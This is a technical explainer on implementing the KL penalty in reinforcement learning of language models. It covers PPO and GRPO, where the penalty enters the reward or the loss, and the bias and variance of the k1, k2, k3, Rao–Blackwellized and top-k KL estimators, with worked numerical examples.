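# Implementing the KL penalty in reinforcement learning of language models: rewards, losses and estimators

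## The KL penalty and the gradient that trains the model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (its reward), and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. RLHF usually also subtracts a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model.

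A program has to estimate the KL divergence from the tokens the model generated, and it can then apply the estimate to either the reward or the loss function. This choice can change what the model learns.

### The objective

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A response y to a prompt x is a sequence of tokens y_1, …, y_T. The model generates y one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary given x and the tokens so far, then sampling one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Here the action is the next token, and the policy π is the model being trained. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning began.

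Training tries to maximize

J = E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where R(x, y) is the reward, E is the average over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from π, and the coefficient β sets how heavily the penalty counts against reward. For two distributions over the same outcomes a, the divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ).

KL(π‖π_ref) is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, π = (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and π_ref = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), the three terms are 0.236, −0.093 and −0.023, which sum to 0.119 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The order matters, since KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.191 nats. The version in the objective, which averages over the policy's own samples, is called reverse KL, and the swapped version is called forward KL.

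The penalty is needed mainly because a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. On other text, optimization can raise the probability of responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, gives this as the purpose of its per-token penalty. Reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's general abilities. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* of a course on RLHF that the InstructGPT models scored worse on public language benchmarks even with the penalty, and that OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the run to recover the lost performance.

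A perfect reward would not remove the problem entirely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing expected reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. With the penalty, the best policy is instead

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the second token in the example earns reward 1 and the others earn 0. Without a penalty the optimum is (0, 1, 0). With β = 1 it is (0.30, 0.64, 0.06), a tilted copy of the reference. With β = 0.2 the second token already takes 99% of the probability.

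Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, who first applied this recipe to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), did not always fix β in advance. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β during training to keep the KL near it. At each step, they took the relative gap between the current KL and the target, clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result, so β changed by at most 2% per step. Small constant values of β are now more common. When a program checks the answer, as with many mathematics problems, the reward leaves less to exploit, and many recipes reduce β or set it to zero.

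### From tokens to whole responses

The KL in the objective compares distributions over entire responses, whereas a language model outputs one token distribution at a time. The link between them is a chain rule. Write s_t for the prompt together with the response's tokens before position t. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | s_1) · π(y_2 | s_2) · … · π(y_T | s_T)

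and π_ref factorizes in the same way. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t δ_t, with δ_t = log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t).

Averaging the left side over responses from π gives the sequence-level KL, by definition. On the right side, hold the prefix s_t fixed and average δ_t over the next token only. That average is the KL between the two next-token distributions at s_t. Doing the same at every position gives

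KL_seq(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t) ) ].

The sequence-level KL is thus the expected sum of token-level KLs, with the prefixes sampled from the policy. Sampling the prefixes from the reference would give a different quantity, as a two-token response shows. Suppose the first position has the distributions of the running example. If the first token is token 1, the second position has the same pair of distributions; otherwise, the two models' distributions there are identical. The sequence-level KL is then 0.119 + 0.70 × 0.119 = 0.203. Sampling the first token from the reference would change the weight on the second term to 0.50 and give 0.179. The example also shows that an early token can raise or lower the divergence that accumulates after it.

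The KL can be computed exactly at one token position, but computing it exactly over whole responses is infeasible. The token-level KL is a sum over the vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries for the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. The sequence-level KL needs one term for every possible response. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the number of terms as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. Even the 24-token continuations in the 2019 experiments allow about 10^113 sequences. Implementations therefore estimate the KL from sampled responses. They run the reference model over the tokens the policy has already generated, record its log-probabilities, and compute δ_t for each token. The sum of the δ_t over a response is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the sequence-level KL. Other single-sample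 formulas can reduce the noise but have other defects.

### The policy gradient

Training needs the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters. The parameters affect the average only by changing which responses appear and how often; the reward for a given response stays the same. For one prompt, the average reward is Σ_y π(y) R(y), and its gradient is Σ_y ∇π(y) R(y). Sampling cannot estimate that sum as it stands, since ∇π is not a probability distribution. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), hence ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and so

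∇E[R] = Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, which a batch of samples can approximate. The vector ∇log π(y) is the score function. It points in the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable, and the reward sets how far to move that way. Because log π(y) is a sum over tokens, the gradient splits by token too:

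∇E[R] = E[ R(y) Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ].

This takes a line or two of code. The program multiplies the summed log-probabilities of each response by its reward R and flips the sign to get a loss, which the software differentiates automatically. The derivation treats R as constant with respect to the parameters, but an estimate of the KL contains log π, which depends on them, so it matters where the penalty enters the code.

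One property of the score function carries much of the later reasoning: its average under the policy is zero. At any prefix s the next-token probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of the sum is zero:

0 = ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = E[ ∇log π(a | s) ].

In the running example, suppose the parameters are three logits, the raw values that a softmax function turns into probabilities. The score for a sampled token is then a vector with 1 at that token's logit and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector π. That gives (0.30, −0.29, −0.01) for token 1, (−0.70, 0.71, −0.01) for token 2 and (−0.70, −0.29, 0.99) for token 3. Weighted by the token probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the three vectors sum to zero. No other probabilities make them cancel, so the identity fails when the samples come from a different distribution. If the tokens came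 from π_ref, for example, the average score of π would be (−0.20, 0.11, 0.09).

### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

The score function averages to zero over the tokens the model might sample at a given position, so adding a multiple of it to the gradient estimate doesn't change the expected gradient, as long as the multiplier doesn't depend on the sampled token. Rewards from before position t are fixed when the model samples token t, so the code can drop them and weight each token's score function by its return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that token to the end of the response. The code can also subtract a baseline from the return-to-go, usually an estimate of the expected return from the prefix s_t.

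Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. If token 2 again earns reward 1 and the others 0, the expected gradient for the first logit is −0.203 with or without a baseline. Using the average reward, 0.29, as the baseline cuts the variance of a single-sample estimate from 0.101 to 0.036. The return minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which measures how much better a token turned out than the policy's average choice at that point.

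Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline, a value model V that is trained alongside the policy to predict the return from each prefix. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for general reinforcement learning, and it became the standard method for early RLHF. The one-step error at each token is the reward at that token plus V at the next prefix minus V at the current one. The advantage of token t is a weighted sum of the errors from t onward, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on when there is no discounting. With λ = 0, the estimate uses the sampled reward at token t and relies on V for all later rewards. With λ = 1, it equals the sampled return minus V. Lambert's *Lecture 3* gives λ = 0.95 as a typical setting for language models.

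PPO also reuses each batch of responses for several updates, and after the first one the policy no longer matches the version that generated the batch. To correct for this the objective multiplies the advantage A_t by an importance weight w_t, the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. The weight could grow without limit, so PPO maximizes

min( w_t · A_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

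with ε often at 0.1 or 0.2. Consider a token whose probability was 0.25 at sampling and is now 0.35, so that w_t = 1.4. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient, because the update has already pushed its probability up far enough. With a negative advantage the full gradient remains and pushes the probability back down.

The value model is expensive. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, counts four models in memory for PPO-style RLHF (policy, value model, reference and reward model), about 56 GB of weights for models of 7 billion parameters, before any optimizer state. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of response i is

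A_i = ( R_i − mean(R) ) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group, and every token of the response receives the same A_i. If one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the other three earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. In the DeepSeekMath run the group size was 64, β was 0.04, and the policy took a single update after each round of sampling.

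### Two places for the penalty

The first option is to put the penalty in the reward, as PPO-style RLHF does. The code computes δ_t for every sampled token and subtracts β·δ_t from that token's reward. The reward model's score R is added only at the last token, so earlier tokens have a reward of −β·δ_t and the last has R − β·δ_T. These rewards are constants, so no gradient flows through them. With β = 0.1, sampling token 1 in the running example (δ = 0.336) lowers the reward by 0.034, while sampling token 3 (δ = −2.303) raises it by 0.230, since the policy favors that token far less than the reference does. The code then computes advantages from the adjusted rewards as usual, and the value model learns to predict returns with the penalty deducted.

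The other option is to add the penalty to the loss, as GRPO does in its original form. The advantages then come from the raw rewards alone. At each token, the code estimates the KL, multiplies it by β, adds it to the clipped policy loss, and differentiates the sum, so gradient flows through the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* explains this choice as a way to keep the advantage calculation simple. It also replaces δ with the estimate r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. PPO's clipping does not apply to the penalty here, whereas a penalty in the reward is part of the advantage that the importance weight multiplies.

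### The other KL in the logs

PPO code often reports a quantity under a name such as "approx KL", which indicates how far the latest updates have moved the current policy π from π_old, the version that generated the current batch. A common estimate is the batch average of log π_old − log π over the sampled tokens. The penalty in the objective uses a different quantity, the reference KL, which compares π with the reference model through log π − log π_ref. The approx KL starts again from zero on each new batch, because π and π_old are identical at the first update. The reference KL is zero at the start of training, when the policy is still a copy of the reference, and can keep growing for the whole run. Many small updates, each with a tiny approx KL, can add up to a large drift from the reference.

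This KL penalty is easily confused with the one in the original PPO paper, which also has a coefficient β. Schulman and colleagues tried subtracting β · KL(π_old‖π) from the objective as an alternative to clipping, halving or doubling β whenever the divergence was too far from a target. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39. Despite the difference in scores, the two methods are closely related. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly.

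Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy but doesn't keep it near π_ref. The reference penalty limits total drift from π_ref, and a training run can use either without the other. According to Lambert, some 2026 recipes for tool-using agents drop the reference penalty and focus on drift from the sampling policy. The reference can also change during a project. In an iterative variant of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* resets π_ref to the current policy at the start of each outer round, so the reference KL returns to zero as the approx KL does, but far less often.

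## Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Measuring the KL and differentiating it are separate problems. A formula can average exactly to the KL and still give the wrong gradient, or the other way round. The measured value matters in its own right because it appears in training logs and, when the penalty is part of the reward, is subtracted directly.

The KL at one token position is a sum over the vocabulary. Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) gives the usual reasons for estimating this sum from samples: the exact sum may need too much computation or memory, it may have no closed form, and code is simpler when it stores one log-probability per token instead of a whole distribution. RLHF libraries commonly use the formulas in the post.

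### Three estimates from one token

The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of the sampled token:

k1 = δ = −log r, with r = π_ref(token) / π(token).

The KL is by definition the average of δ under the policy, so k1 is value-unbiased, but it is noisy. The log-ratio is positive for tokens that the policy favors more than the reference does and negative for tokens it favors less, and these values mostly cancel in the average, leaving a small KL. In the running example, the KL is 0.119, while k1 is 0.336 for token 1, −0.322 for token 2 and −2.303 for token 3. All three values are far from the KL, and 30% of samples give a negative estimate even though the KL can't be negative.

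Statisticians reduce this kind of noise with a control variate, a second quantity that has an average of zero and tends to be high when the first is low. Adding it leaves the average alone and cancels part of the scatter. Schulman uses r − 1, which has an average of zero because

E[r] = Σ_a π(a) · π_ref(a) / π(a) = Σ_a π_ref(a) = 1.

Therefore −log r + λ(r − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL for any constant λ. The two parts do pull against each other, since a large r makes −log r negative and r − 1 positive. The value of λ that minimizes the variance depends on both full distributions, which are exactly what the program is trying not to compute, so Schulman sets λ = 1:

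k3 = r − 1 − log r.

This choice also ensures that k3 is never negative. Because log r is concave, it lies below its tangent line r − 1 everywhere except at r = 1, where the two touch. k3 is the vertical gap between them, so it is zero at r = 1 and positive everywhere else.

Schulman's other formula is k2 = δ²/2, which is never negative either, but is biased. The running example shows all three:

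| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | | |
| r | 0.714 | 1.379 | 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| k1 | 0.336 | −0.322 | −2.303 | 0.119 | 0.148 |
| k2 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 2.651 | 0.081 | 0.067 |
| k3 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 6.697 | 0.119 | 0.437 |

k1 and k3 average to the true KL, and k2 comes out 32% too low. More surprisingly, k3 has about three times the variance of k1, although its purpose was to reduce it.

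### Why k2 works only for similar models

Since r = e^(−δ), k3 can be written as a series in the log-ratio:

k3 = e^(−δ) − 1 + δ = δ²/2 − δ³/6 + δ⁴/24 − …

k2 is the leading term when k3 is expanded in powers of δ. At δ = 0.1 the next term is about 3% of k2, so the two estimators nearly agree. At token 3, where δ = −2.303, k2 gives 2.651 and k3 gives 6.697. Because k3 is unbiased, the bias of k2 is the average of k2 − k3. This bias can be positive or negative, because k2 is higher than k3 for tokens with positive δ and lower for tokens with negative δ.

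Schulman reaches the same conclusion through f-divergences, a family of measures of the form E[f(r)] that includes the KL, for which f(r) = −log r. When two distributions are close, r stays near 1, and every smooth f-divergence is approximately the same quadratic distance times f″(1). This second derivative is 1 for both −log r and (log r)²/2, the function behind k2. An f-divergence requires f to be convex, and (log r)²/2 is not convex for r above e ≈ 2.72, but the approximation depends only on the second derivative at 1.

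Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with standard deviation 1, where the true KL is known, using ten million samples. When the means were 0.1 apart, giving a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 sample was 20 times the KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that ratio, so k1 needed about 200 times as many as k3. The bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the means were 1 apart, giving a KL of 0.5, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 overestimated the KL by 25% on average. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, since it was unbiased and slightly less noisy.

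By then, though, k3 had lost most of its advantage over k1, and at larger shifts it has the higher variance. For these normal distributions with means μ apart, the variance of k1 is μ² and that of k3 is e^(μ²) − 1 − μ². The two are equal at a KL of about 0.63. At a KL of 2, the variance is 4 for k1 and 49.6 for k3.

### Rare tokens and the chi-square divergence

The variance of r determines whether the control variate helps. It equals the chi-square divergence from the reference to the policy,

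χ²(π_ref‖π) = Σ_a (π_ref(a) − π(a))² / π(a) = E[(r − 1)²],

as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point out. The other ingredient is the covariance between k1 and r − 1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that it is exactly −KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. Together they give

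Var(k3) = Var(k1) − 2 · [ KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π) ] + χ²(π_ref‖π).

So k3 has lower variance than k1 only when the chi-square divergence is less than twice the sum of the two KLs. In the running example, that sum is 0.119 + 0.191 = 0.310 and the chi-square divergence is 0.909. The variance of k3 is therefore 0.148 − 0.620 + 0.909 = 0.437, compared with 0.148 for k1.

Token 3 alone contributes 0.81 of the 0.909 because the policy picks it with probability 0.01, the reference picks it with probability 0.1, and the chi-square sum divides by π. A batch of 50 tokens has a 61% chance of containing no token 3, and its k3 average then lies between 0.051 and 0.058, less than half the true KL. Estimates from such batches are misleading because they agree closely with one another but are all too low. Each occurrence of token 3 adds 6.697 / 50 = 0.134 to the average.

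For a policy of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and a reference of (0.45, 0.33, 0.22), the KL is 0.0050. The values of k1 for the three tokens are 0.105, −0.095 and −0.095, so every sample is about 20 times the KL in magnitude, and on average half have the wrong sign. The values of k3 are 0.0054, 0.0047 and 0.0047. The variance is 0.0101 for k1 and 0.00000011 for k3, a ratio of about 90,000. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes about 40,000 tokens with k1 and only one with k3. In the running example, the same relative accuracy takes about 1,000 tokens with k1 and 3,100 with k3.

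Amini and colleagues give the best λ as the covariance divided by the variance of r, with the sign reversed. For the close pair it is 1.003, so Schulman's λ = 1 is almost ideal. For the running example it is 0.34, which would cut the variance to 0.042, less than a third of k1's. A program could estimate λ from an initial set of samples, but rare tokens dominate the variance of r and make that estimate unreliable too.

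Training can create much worse cases than token 3. Suppose the reference picks a token 1% of the time, and training lowers its probability under the policy to one in a million. That token changes the KL by less than 0.00001 and adds less than 0.0001 to the variance of k1. But it adds about 100 to the chi-square divergence, and k3 is almost 10,000 when the policy samples it. One such sample in a batch of 100,000 tokens raises the logged average by about 0.1.

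Liu and colleagues give two counterexamples to the idea that k3 is always safe. In the first, the policy is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the reference is uniform on 0 to 2, so r = 0.5 for every sample. The KL is log 2 ≈ 0.693, but k3 always returns 0.193. The estimator is biased even though the KL is finite, because half of the reference's probability lies where the policy never samples, so r averages 0.5 rather than 1.

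In the other counterexample, k3 is unbiased but has infinite variance. For normal distributions, the variance of k3 is finite only if the policy's variance is more than half the reference's. Liu and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from a policy with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, against a reference with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true KL is 1.134. Over four runs, k1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 per sample. The k3 averages were 0.81, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.98, with standard deviations of 8.8, 4.1, 1.5 and 26.7. All four k3 averages are too low because, as in the small batches above, the values that would raise the average are too rare to appear reliably.

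Neither counterexample strictly applies to a language model. A softmax gives every token some probability, so r averages to 1, and a finite vocabulary keeps the chi-square divergence finite. But the divergence can still be so large that an estimate from 10,000 samples behaves as if it were infinite.

A program can also break the first condition by sampling from a different distribution than the one it scores. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the documentation of a TorchRL function, warns that k3 is unbiased only when the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the program passes in. Suppose a sampler discards tokens with a probability below 2%, but the code computes log-probabilities from the full distribution. In the running example, token 3 then never appears, and k3 averages 0.053 while k1 averages 0.144. Neither average equals the full policy's KL of 0.119 or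 the truncated policy's KL of 0.154.

Tang and Munos tested the estimators on a problem between these extremes. They used 100 possible outcomes, drew the reference's logits from a standard normal distribution, and added a second standard normal draw to each to get the policy's logits. They averaged each estimate over n samples and measured its squared error against the exact KL over 100 repetitions. For small n, both k2 and k3 had lower error than k1. For large n, k2 stopped improving because more samples don't reduce its bias, while k3 kept a lower error than k1. This agrees with the variance formula. Noise of that size gives a KL of roughly 0.5, as in Schulman's second test, where k3 is still slightly better than k1.

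### One ratio per token or one per response

k1 gives the same total whether the code applies it to each token or to the whole response, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. k2 and k3 are not linear in δ, so applying the formula to each token and adding the results generally gives a different value from adding the log-ratios and applying the formula once.

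If the close pair above, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) against (0.45, 0.33, 0.22), describes each of 1,000 positions independently, the sequence-level KL is 5.03. Summing either k3 or k1 over the tokens averages to this value, with a variance of 0.0001 for k3 and 10 for k1. Applying k3 to the ratio for the whole response raises its variance to about 21,000, because 1 + χ² is 1.01 at each position and multiplies across positions, and 1.01 to the power of 1,000 is about 21,000. For k2, the average changes too, from 5.05 when summed over the tokens to 17.7 when the formula is applied to the total log-ratio.

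Amini and colleagues measured this effect on a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews. They fine-tuned it toward positive reviews with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Using 512 prompts of two to eight tokens and 4,000 sampled responses per prompt, they estimated the KL between the two versions at 6.76 nats per response. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, aggregated over the prompts. The k3 formula on whole-response ratios gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. An optimal λ, computed from 1,000 samples, removed the bias but only brought the standard deviation back to 0.16, the same as k1.

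They attribute the large variance to negative reviews, which the original model writes readily and the fine-tuned model almost never writes. They attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing r. Undersampling of rare responses would also lower the average, as it did in Liu and colleagues' runs. The experiment is strong evidence against using k3 on whole responses, but it provides little evidence about GRPO's version, which uses a separate ratio for every token and can behave well on the same pair of models.

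### Summing over the vocabulary

All three formulas look at the probability of just one token, although a language model computes the probability of every token before it samples. A program that keeps both full distributions can calculate the token-level KL exactly, so at a given prefix there is no sampling noise. The variance in the running example goes from 0.148 with k1 to zero. The prefixes still come from sampling, so the sum of the exact KLs along a response remains a random estimate of the sequence-level KL:

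KL_RB = Σ_t Σ_a π(a | s_t) · log( π(a | s_t) / π_ref(a | s_t) ).

Amini and colleagues call it the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, after a classical result that replacing an estimate with its average given known information can't increase its variance. Here the known information is the prefix, and averaging δ_t over the next token gives the exact next-token KL. The estimate is unbiased by the chain rule for sequence-level KL, and never negative because each term is a KL.

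In the earlier two-token example, the models differ at the second position only if the first token is token 1. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 0.238 in that case and 0.119 otherwise, so its mean is 0.203 and its variance is 0.003. Summing k1 over the two tokens gives the same mean but a variance of 0.291, about 97 times as large.

The gain on the film-review model was much smaller. With one response per prompt, the Rao–Blackwellized estimate had a standard deviation of 0.11, against 0.16 for k1, so its variance was about half as large. With ten responses per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.05. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate varied least of all the estimates Amini and colleagues tried. Its remaining noise comes from differences between the sampled prefixes, which summing over the next token can't remove.

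Amini and colleagues also present a theorem that the variance of this estimator never exceeds that of the summed k1 values. This holds at each position and usually for the sum, but not always, because the variance of a sum also depends on the covariance between positions. Suppose the policy picks between two first tokens with probability 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. After token 1 the models agree. After token 2 the policy always picks one particular token, to which the reference gives probability 0.1. The summed k1 is 0.223 for the first response and −0.182 + 2.303 = 2.120 for the second, so its variance is 0.90. The exact KLs sum to 0.020 and 2.323, so their variance is 1.33. The exact sum varies more because it replaces the first log-ratio with its mean, so the low log-ratio of token 2 no longer partly offsets the high one that follows.

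Computing the exact KL can take much more memory than estimating it from sampled tokens, depending on what the program has to store. Amini and colleagues count arithmetic operations and find that the extra sum over the vocabulary doesn't change the order of the total, because the model already does more work per vocabulary entry to compute the logits. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, count memory and reach a less favorable conclusion. They write that current vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With 130,000 tokens and four bytes per log-probability, storing both models' distributions takes 1.04 MB per position, compared with 8 bytes for k1. That comes to 1.04 GB for a 1,000-token response and 67 GB for a GRPO group of 64 such responses. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary needs 0.4 MB per position, so the same group would still take 26 GB.

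A program that needs only the value of the KL can avoid most of this by processing a few positions at a time and discarding the distributions. But it then needs both models' outputs on the same machine at the same time, while a typical training setup runs the reference model in a separate pass and keeps only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

Amini and colleagues also used a matching Rao–Blackwellized estimate of the gradient to train the film-review model by reinforcement learning, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They ran each version five times. Reward and KL varied widely between runs with the single-token estimate, while runs with the new estimate gave consistently high rewards at moderate KL. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and picked out the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Of these, 76% came from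 the Rao–Blackwellized runs, and 95% when they counted only models with a KL below 5. This is good evidence that less noise in the penalty helps a small model on a simple task. The comparison was with k1, so it doesn't show how much the method would gain over k3 applied token by token.

### Summing over the most likely tokens

A compromise is to compute the sum exactly for the tokens that carry most of the probability and to sample the rest. Zhang and Ba take the k most probable tokens under the policy, a set Q, and let m be the total probability of all other tokens. They draw one extra token z from those others, in proportion to their probabilities, and estimate

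KL_topk = Σ_{a in Q} π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) + m · log( π(z) / π_ref(z) ).

The extra draw is separate from the token that the policy adds to the response. The estimate is value-unbiased for every k. With k = 0 it is k1, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is the exact sum. The full formula has one more term, which is always zero in value and only corrects the gradient.

In the running example with k = 1, the exact part is 0.70 × 0.336 = 0.236 and m = 0.30. If z is token 2, which happens 97% of the time, the estimate is 0.236 − 0.096 = 0.139. If z is token 3, the estimate is 0.236 − 0.691 = −0.455. The average is again 0.119, and the variance is 0.011, about 13 times lower than k1's. Like k1, the estimate can be negative. With k = 2, only token 3 is left to sample, so the result is exact.

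Multiplying by m reduces the noise. The variance of the top-k estimate is m² times the variance of δ among the remaining tokens, while the variance of k1 is at least m times that variance. If the k most likely tokens hold 90% of the probability, the variance falls at least tenfold. Another version avoids sampling z by reusing the policy's own sampled token, counting it only when it falls outside Q. It is also unbiased but noisier, with a variance of 0.069 in the example.

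For k = 32, the program stores 32 log-probabilities from each model, 32 token numbers, and a few values for z at each position. This takes about 400 bytes per position, or 0.4 MB for a response of 1,000 tokens and 26 MB for a group of 64 such responses. The full distributions over the 130,000-token vocabulary take about 2,600 times as much.

Dropping the sampled term simplifies the estimate and removes its noise, but biases it. In the running example, the sum over the two most likely tokens is 0.142, which is 19% too high because the missing token contributes a negative amount. Zhang and Ba studied this trade-off on simulated distributions over 32,000 tokens. They adjusted the policy so that its 32 most likely tokens held between 20% and 90% of the probability, varied k from 4 to 256, and averaged over up to 32,768 sampled tokens. They measured the error in the gradient of the KL and didn't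 report the variance of the KL estimate itself. The unbiased top-k estimate had a lower error than the single-token estimate in every setting. It had a lower error than the truncated sum only above a threshold number of samples, because the truncated sum has no sampling noise but its bias doesn't shrink with more samples.

In training, the truncated sum did almost as well as the full estimate. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, using the top-k method with the forward KL, k = 32, and a reference that was a slow moving average of the policy. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 42.3% with the full estimate and 42.2% with the truncated sum. It was 34.8% with GRPO's ordinary k3 penalty and the same moving reference.

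Less noise is a plausible cause of the gap between 34.8% and 42.3%, because automatic differentiation of k3 also pushes the policy to reduce the forward KL, so both runs had the same target. But the top-k run also used half the learning rate, which weakens the comparison. Reverse KL with top-k reached only 36.4%, but this rose to 42.5% when Zhang and Ba added a term that shifts probability away from the likeliest tokens. With that term, it still reached 41.6% when the estimate reused the policy's own token in place of z. The direction of the penalty and how much randomness it preserves therefore mattered, as well as the precision of the estimate.

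## Subtracting the penalty from per-token rewards

PPO-style RLHF treats the KL estimate as a plain number. The program subtracts it from the reward, and the policy gradient handles it like any other reward. Ziegler and colleagues, who built on earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, wrote the penalized reward for a whole response:

R(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used the same formula to train models that summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* specifies a penalty at each token, which became the standard approach. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it.

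### One round of training

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and the program stores log π(y_t | s_t) for every sampled token.
2. The reference model processes the same tokens. The program stores its log-probabilities and computes δ_t.
3. Each token receives the reward −β·δ_t.
4. The reward model scores the finished response, and the program adds the score R to the reward of the last token.
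5. The value model predicts the return from each prefix, and the program combines predictions and rewards into one advantage per token.
6. The policy and the value model take several gradient steps on the batch, while the rewards and advantages stay fixed. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both made four passes over each batch.

Suppose the running example's distributions apply at three positions, the policy samples tokens 1, 3 and 2, the score is 1, and β = 0.1. The penalties alone give rewards of −0.034, +0.230 and +0.032, and adding the score raises the last reward to 1.032. The returns-to-go are then 1.229, 1.262 and 1.032.

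The stored log-probabilities have to be reproducible. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarization pipeline with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability on each pass, so δ_t would contain noise unrelated to drift.

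Sampling temperature can cause a similar mismatch. Ziegler and colleagues wanted less random text than the pretrained model produces, so they divided its logits by a constant below 1 before training. They used the sharpened model as both the starting policy and the reference, so the program could sample from the same distribution it scored.

### Why the gradient is unbiased

Write D(y) for the sum of the log-ratios δ_t over a response. The sequence-level KL is the average of D(y) under the policy, Σ_y π(y) D(y). Both factors depend on the parameters, so its gradient has two parts:

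∇KL_seq = Σ_y ∇π(y) · D(y) + Σ_y π(y) · ∇D(y).

The reference is frozen, so ∇D(y) = ∇log π(y). The second sum is therefore the average score function under the policy, which is zero. Rewriting ∇π(y) as π(y) ∇log π(y) in the first sum gives

∇KL_seq = E[ D(y) ∇log π(y) ].

The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient with D(y) in place of the reward. If a program subtracts β·D(y) from the reward and treats this penalty as a constant, the expected update is ∇E[R] − β·∇KL_seq, which is exactly the gradient of the penalized objective. Blocking the gradient through δ doesn't change the expected update, because the term it removes averages to zero.

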